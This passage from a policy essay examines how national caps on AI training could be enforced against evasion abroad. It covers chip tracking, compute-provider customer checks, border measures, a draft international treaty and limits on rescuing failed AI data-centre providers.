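where w is the share of the bank's private lending in a country and b is that country's rate. Suppose a German bank does 70% of its lending in Germany, where the rate is 0.5%, and 30% in Britain, where it is 2%. Its buffer is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 2%, or 0.95%. If Britain raises its rate to 2.5%, the German regulator raises the bank's buffer to 1.1%. The bank's London branch then has no advantage over a British bank from the change.

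This prevents much of the evasion through foreign branches. It would not have stopped the British leakage of 1998–2007, because the regulator changed requirements one bank at a time and had no national rate for other regulators to copy. It also does not cover non-banks, so a company can still borrow from a private credit fund.

A German regulator has its own reasons to cooperate, since a British credit boom could cause losses at German banks and the regulator expects Britain to reciprocate. A country that takes in displaced AI data centres has weaker reasons, because it gains rent, jobs and tax revenue and bears only part of any worldwide risk. It might still cooperate if it shared the fear behind the cap or wanted something else from the United States.

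Governments would also have to agree which country's limit applied. For a loan, it is the limit in the borrower's country. A deployment cap could likewise depend on the user's country, but for a training run, the developer, the chips and the future users may all be in different countries.

### Chip registries

Controls on scarce inputs can reach a foreign developer without its government's help. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. A few governments could therefore record most new AI chips as they left the factory.

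The chips are harder to follow after that. A typical smuggler imports them legally into a third country through a shell company, relabels them and ships them to China, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The shell company then disappears. BIS has few people to investigate such cases.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track exported advanced chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists inspections, sworn statements from companies and electronic signals as possible methods. In the signal method, a trusted server in a known place contacts the chip, verifies its identity and times its reply. At the speed of light in optical fibre, a reply within four milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 kilometres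 away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was still in Johor and not in China.

In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September that signals were also the cheapest method.

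On November 30, before the Chip Security Act had become law, Nvidia said it would require customers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install software that can show where the chips are. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by December 4.

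Tracking would mainly stop smuggling. It would not let anyone switch off a chip that turned up in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

Informants can report chip smuggling that trackers miss. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports. The bill still needed a House vote when Mangalorean published *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

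### Customer checks

When a Chinese developer rents a chip in Johor, the chip is still where its owner said it would be, so officials depend on the data centre to find out who is using it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that companies renting out computing power should check their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and report the riskiest customers.

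These companies already have much of the information they would need, because they bill by the chip-hour. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Egan and Heim argue that renting allows more precise control than selling, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold.

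*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for these companies: protecting models from theft, recording how much computing each customer uses, verifying customers' identities and activities, and refusing service to those who break the rules. A developer that owns its data centres, such as Google, would have to treat itself as a customer. Otherwise it could avoid the system.

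Providers can probably tell a large training run from everyday use of a finished model, and measure the run's size, without reading the customer's data. But they would need to see the developer's code and data to tell which texts it trained on or whether it ran a safety test. Providers could therefore help enforce a compute cap more easily than a deployment cap that depends on what a model can do. Enforcement also has to cover many countries, because Heim and colleagues expect developers to move to places with weaker checks.

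The United States has adopted only parts of this. In October 2023 President Biden ordered rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models. The Commerce Department proposed the rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later.

Jones Day explains that the November 2026 remote-access rule requires hardware suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have links to China or other restricted countries, and to warn buyers that serving such customers may require a licence. The same month, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These measures are meant to find Chinese customers, but under an American compute cap, officials would need the same information about American developers, at home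 and abroad.

Customer checks can fail if a developer divides its work among providers that each see only a small part. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to prevent this, and ask the government to explain how to do so without breaking competition law. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that developers could escape registration rules by spreading training over many small sites. Rahman recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration thresholds based on both memory and computing power.

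### Border measures in force

The EU protects its carbon market with a carbon border charge on imported steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge applies to imports since January 2026, and importers will start buying certificates for them in 2027. Suppose making a tonne of Turkish steel causes two tonnes of emissions, the European carbon price is €75 per tonne of emissions and the steelmaker has already paid €20 per tonne of emissions in Turkey. The full charge would be 2 × (75 − 20), or €110. Importers pay less at first, because European steelmakers still get some free permits, which the EU will phase out by 2034.

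Europe's carbon border charge removes most of the advantage of moving a steelworks abroad to sell back into Europe. It does not help European steelmakers that compete in Asia, and foreign producers can send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. A similar rule for AI could charge or block services that use models trained above the cap. However, officials would have to find out how a foreign developer had trained its model, and the rule would not affect a developer that sold nothing in the country.

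The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, above all the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Members stopped importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and exporting them to non-members in 1993, and they restricted imports of products that contained them. Non-members could keep trading if they showed that they obeyed the limits. A country that stayed out could avoid the treaty's duties, but it lost customers and supplies as more countries joined. South Korea joined in 1992, partly to protect its exports. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

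Trade limits were only one reason for this success. Rich countries paid for poorer ones to change their factories and gave them ten extra years to comply, and chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Scientists could also detect cheating. In the 2010s, they noticed an unexpected rise in one CFC in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A training run leaves no such trace in the air, and companies have no equally profitable substitute for the most capable AI models.

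The remote-access rule includes a warning to foreign governments that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter export licensing, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

### Border measures still proposed

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill that would halt data-centre construction, contains a clause similar to the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. The clause would ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those needed to end the American moratorium. Those laws include a requirement for government approval of AI products.

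The ban would start the day the bill became law. Probably no country has all these laws today, so at first almost no American AI chips could lawfully go abroad for large-scale AI. This would keep foreign firms from buying the chips that American firms could no longer install, but it would also give foreign governments a strong reason to build supply chains without American technology. The clause's effect on chips shipped directly from Taiwan would depend on how the Commerce Department applied its existing rules for foreign products made with American technology.

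The clause also has a gap, because it does not require other countries to stop building. If Japan passed comparable laws before Congress did, it could import American chips and keep expanding its data centres while construction in the United States remained frozen.

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said that American companies could build data centres abroad but would pay a "tremendous tax", according to Gulf News. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that he gave no rate and had not discussed the idea with officials beforehand. He said he wanted to keep data centres out of China's hands, and he urged American communities to accept more of them.

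The same tax could make a domestic cap harder to evade by discouraging capped firms from moving abroad. But foreign companies could build the data centres instead and rent them to American developers, unless the tax also covered rent. It would also penalise data centres that must be abroad because foreign privacy laws require companies to keep data there.

### How governments and companies respond to each other

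Each remedy changes what companies and foreign governments do next. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game in which a government decides whether to set a rule and a company decides whether to obey or evade it. If the company evades it, the government either tolerates the evasion or enforces the rule more strictly, for example by applying it abroad. Finally, the company can leave the market.

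Suppose a company earns $100 million a year in a country and would have to spend $30 million to comply with a rule. If it evades the rule, it has a 10% chance of a $200 million fine. Evasion then costs $20 million on average, which looks cheaper than complying. If regulators raise the chance of a fine to 20%, the average cost rises to $40 million, and the company has a reason to comply. But if compliance costs $120 million, stricter enforcement may drive the company out of the country.

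Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes when many countries regulate at once. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each on one country's AI cap.

| Outcome | What governments and companies do | Likely effect on a national cap |
|---|---|---|
| Separate local rules | Governments keep different rules and accept some evasion | Some activity leaks |
| Common rules | Governments coordinate or recognise each other's rules | Firms gain little by moving between these countries |
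| One country's rule spreads | Companies follow the strictest rule everywhere to avoid making several versions | Some foreign activity follows the cap too |
| Fragmentation | Companies build separate products or leave some markets | A deployment cap may work at home but has little effect abroad |

Companies sometimes follow one jurisdiction's rule everywhere, as Apple did when it switched its phones to USB-C worldwide after the EU required it. A ban on large training runs is unlikely to spread this way. Apple saved money by making one kind of phone, but a developer that stopped large training runs everywhere would give up its next product.

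Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, with some cooperation among allies. They also warn that companies could persuade governments to agree on weak common rules. Coordination would then stop migration only because the rules would be too weak to be worth avoiding.

### An international agreement

Scher and colleagues argue that only an agreement covering every country could stop superintelligence. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years.

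The draft agreement would give each member 120 days to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a monitored facility and submit a register. The member would have to update the register at least every 90 days. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training run between 10²² FLOP and the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of models that existed before the agreement could not exceed 10²³ FLOP.

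The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would gradually weaken a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given performance falls to a third of its previous level each year. After three years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could then match the performance of a 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP run today. Restricting research is a major drawback, and governments would have to monitor thousands of scientists as well as chips.

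The United States and China would control the main decisions, and each could block the other. If they agreed that a site was suspicious, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

A country that stayed outside would benefit from the members' restraint and could attract their researchers and investors. To counter this, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders but would approve chip sales to one another. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

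A country that already had many AI chips could keep using them after others stopped selling it new ones. If a country outside the rules owned 1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, its 200,000 could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in under four hours. Export limits would reduce its computing power over several years as its chips aged and broke, so the danger would be greatest at the start, when most of them still worked.

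Countries could also join, build up their supply of chips and then leave. The draft therefore makes chip-making equipment harder to transfer than chips, even between members, and lets the United States and China limit the number of chips made each year. It would also let members sabotage or attack a data centre if sanctions and other pressure failed. Such a threat might deter a small country but could start a war with a large one.

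The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left. The Montreal Protocol could protect most of the ozone layer even if a few countries cheated. But if one superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe, an AI treaty would need almost complete compliance.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement. They propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures, then adding the limits in stages.

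### Limiting rescues

If some activity escapes all these measures, governments can still try to reduce what its failure would cost the public. One way is to stop parent companies from promising support. A 2017 EU law banned such promises for money market funds, to protect the parents and to stop investors from relying on their support. But the ban did not remove the reason for public support. When investors rushed to withdraw in March 2020, the European Central Bank's purchases of short-term company debt helped to ease the pressure on the funds.

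A similar ban could stop Google from guaranteeing Fluidstack's rent. Lenders would then charge new providers more, which would slow their growth and reduce migration. But Google can afford the guarantee, and without that guarantee more of the losses could fall on insurers and pension funds. A ban makes more sense if the guarantor is a bank or another firm that the government might have to rescue.

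Capital requirements reduce losses without specifying who may help. In the earlier example, a lender lost $120 million on a $700 million loan for $1 billion of chips. If the law had limited the loan to $500 million, the provider would have owed $300 million when it failed, and the lender could have recovered all of it by selling the chips for 30% of their original price.

A domestic regulator cannot set capital requirements for a foreign provider, but it can require its own banks and insurers to hold more capital against their loans and guarantees to that provider. The rules on conduits before 2008 largely failed to require this for guarantees. The disadvantage is that lending may move to private funds, as leveraged lending did when banks faced stricter treatment.

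S. 4214 would restrict public help more directly. The laws needed to end its moratorium would have to ban government subsidies for building, upgrading or operating AI data centres completed or upgraded afterwards. This might stop a government from paying a bankrupt centre's electricity bill, even if hospitals depended on the service. But Congress could lift the ban in a crisis, as it lifted its ban on guaranteeing money market funds in 2020.

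Wind-down plans make it easier to let a firm fail. Large American banks have to explain to regulators how they could go bankrupt without a public rescue. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the largest and made them fix the problems. But a plan helps only if officials are willing to use it. Switzerland had prepared one for Credit Suisse. When the bank was failing in March 2023, the government instead arranged a takeover by UBS and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses.

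An AI provider's plan could include naming companies able to take over its customers, keeping the customers' data ready to transfer and setting aside money to run the service in the meantime. Running a 100-megawatt data centre for six months would cost about $30 million for electricity, plus wages and rent. The federal charters in the superintelligence bill could make such a plan a condition of doing business.

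When a provider is based abroad, governments can put the duty on its customers instead. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important part of their business, wherever the supplier is based. If this duty were extended to hospitals and other essential services, they would have to pay to keep a second supplier ready, but they would depend less on any one provider's survival.
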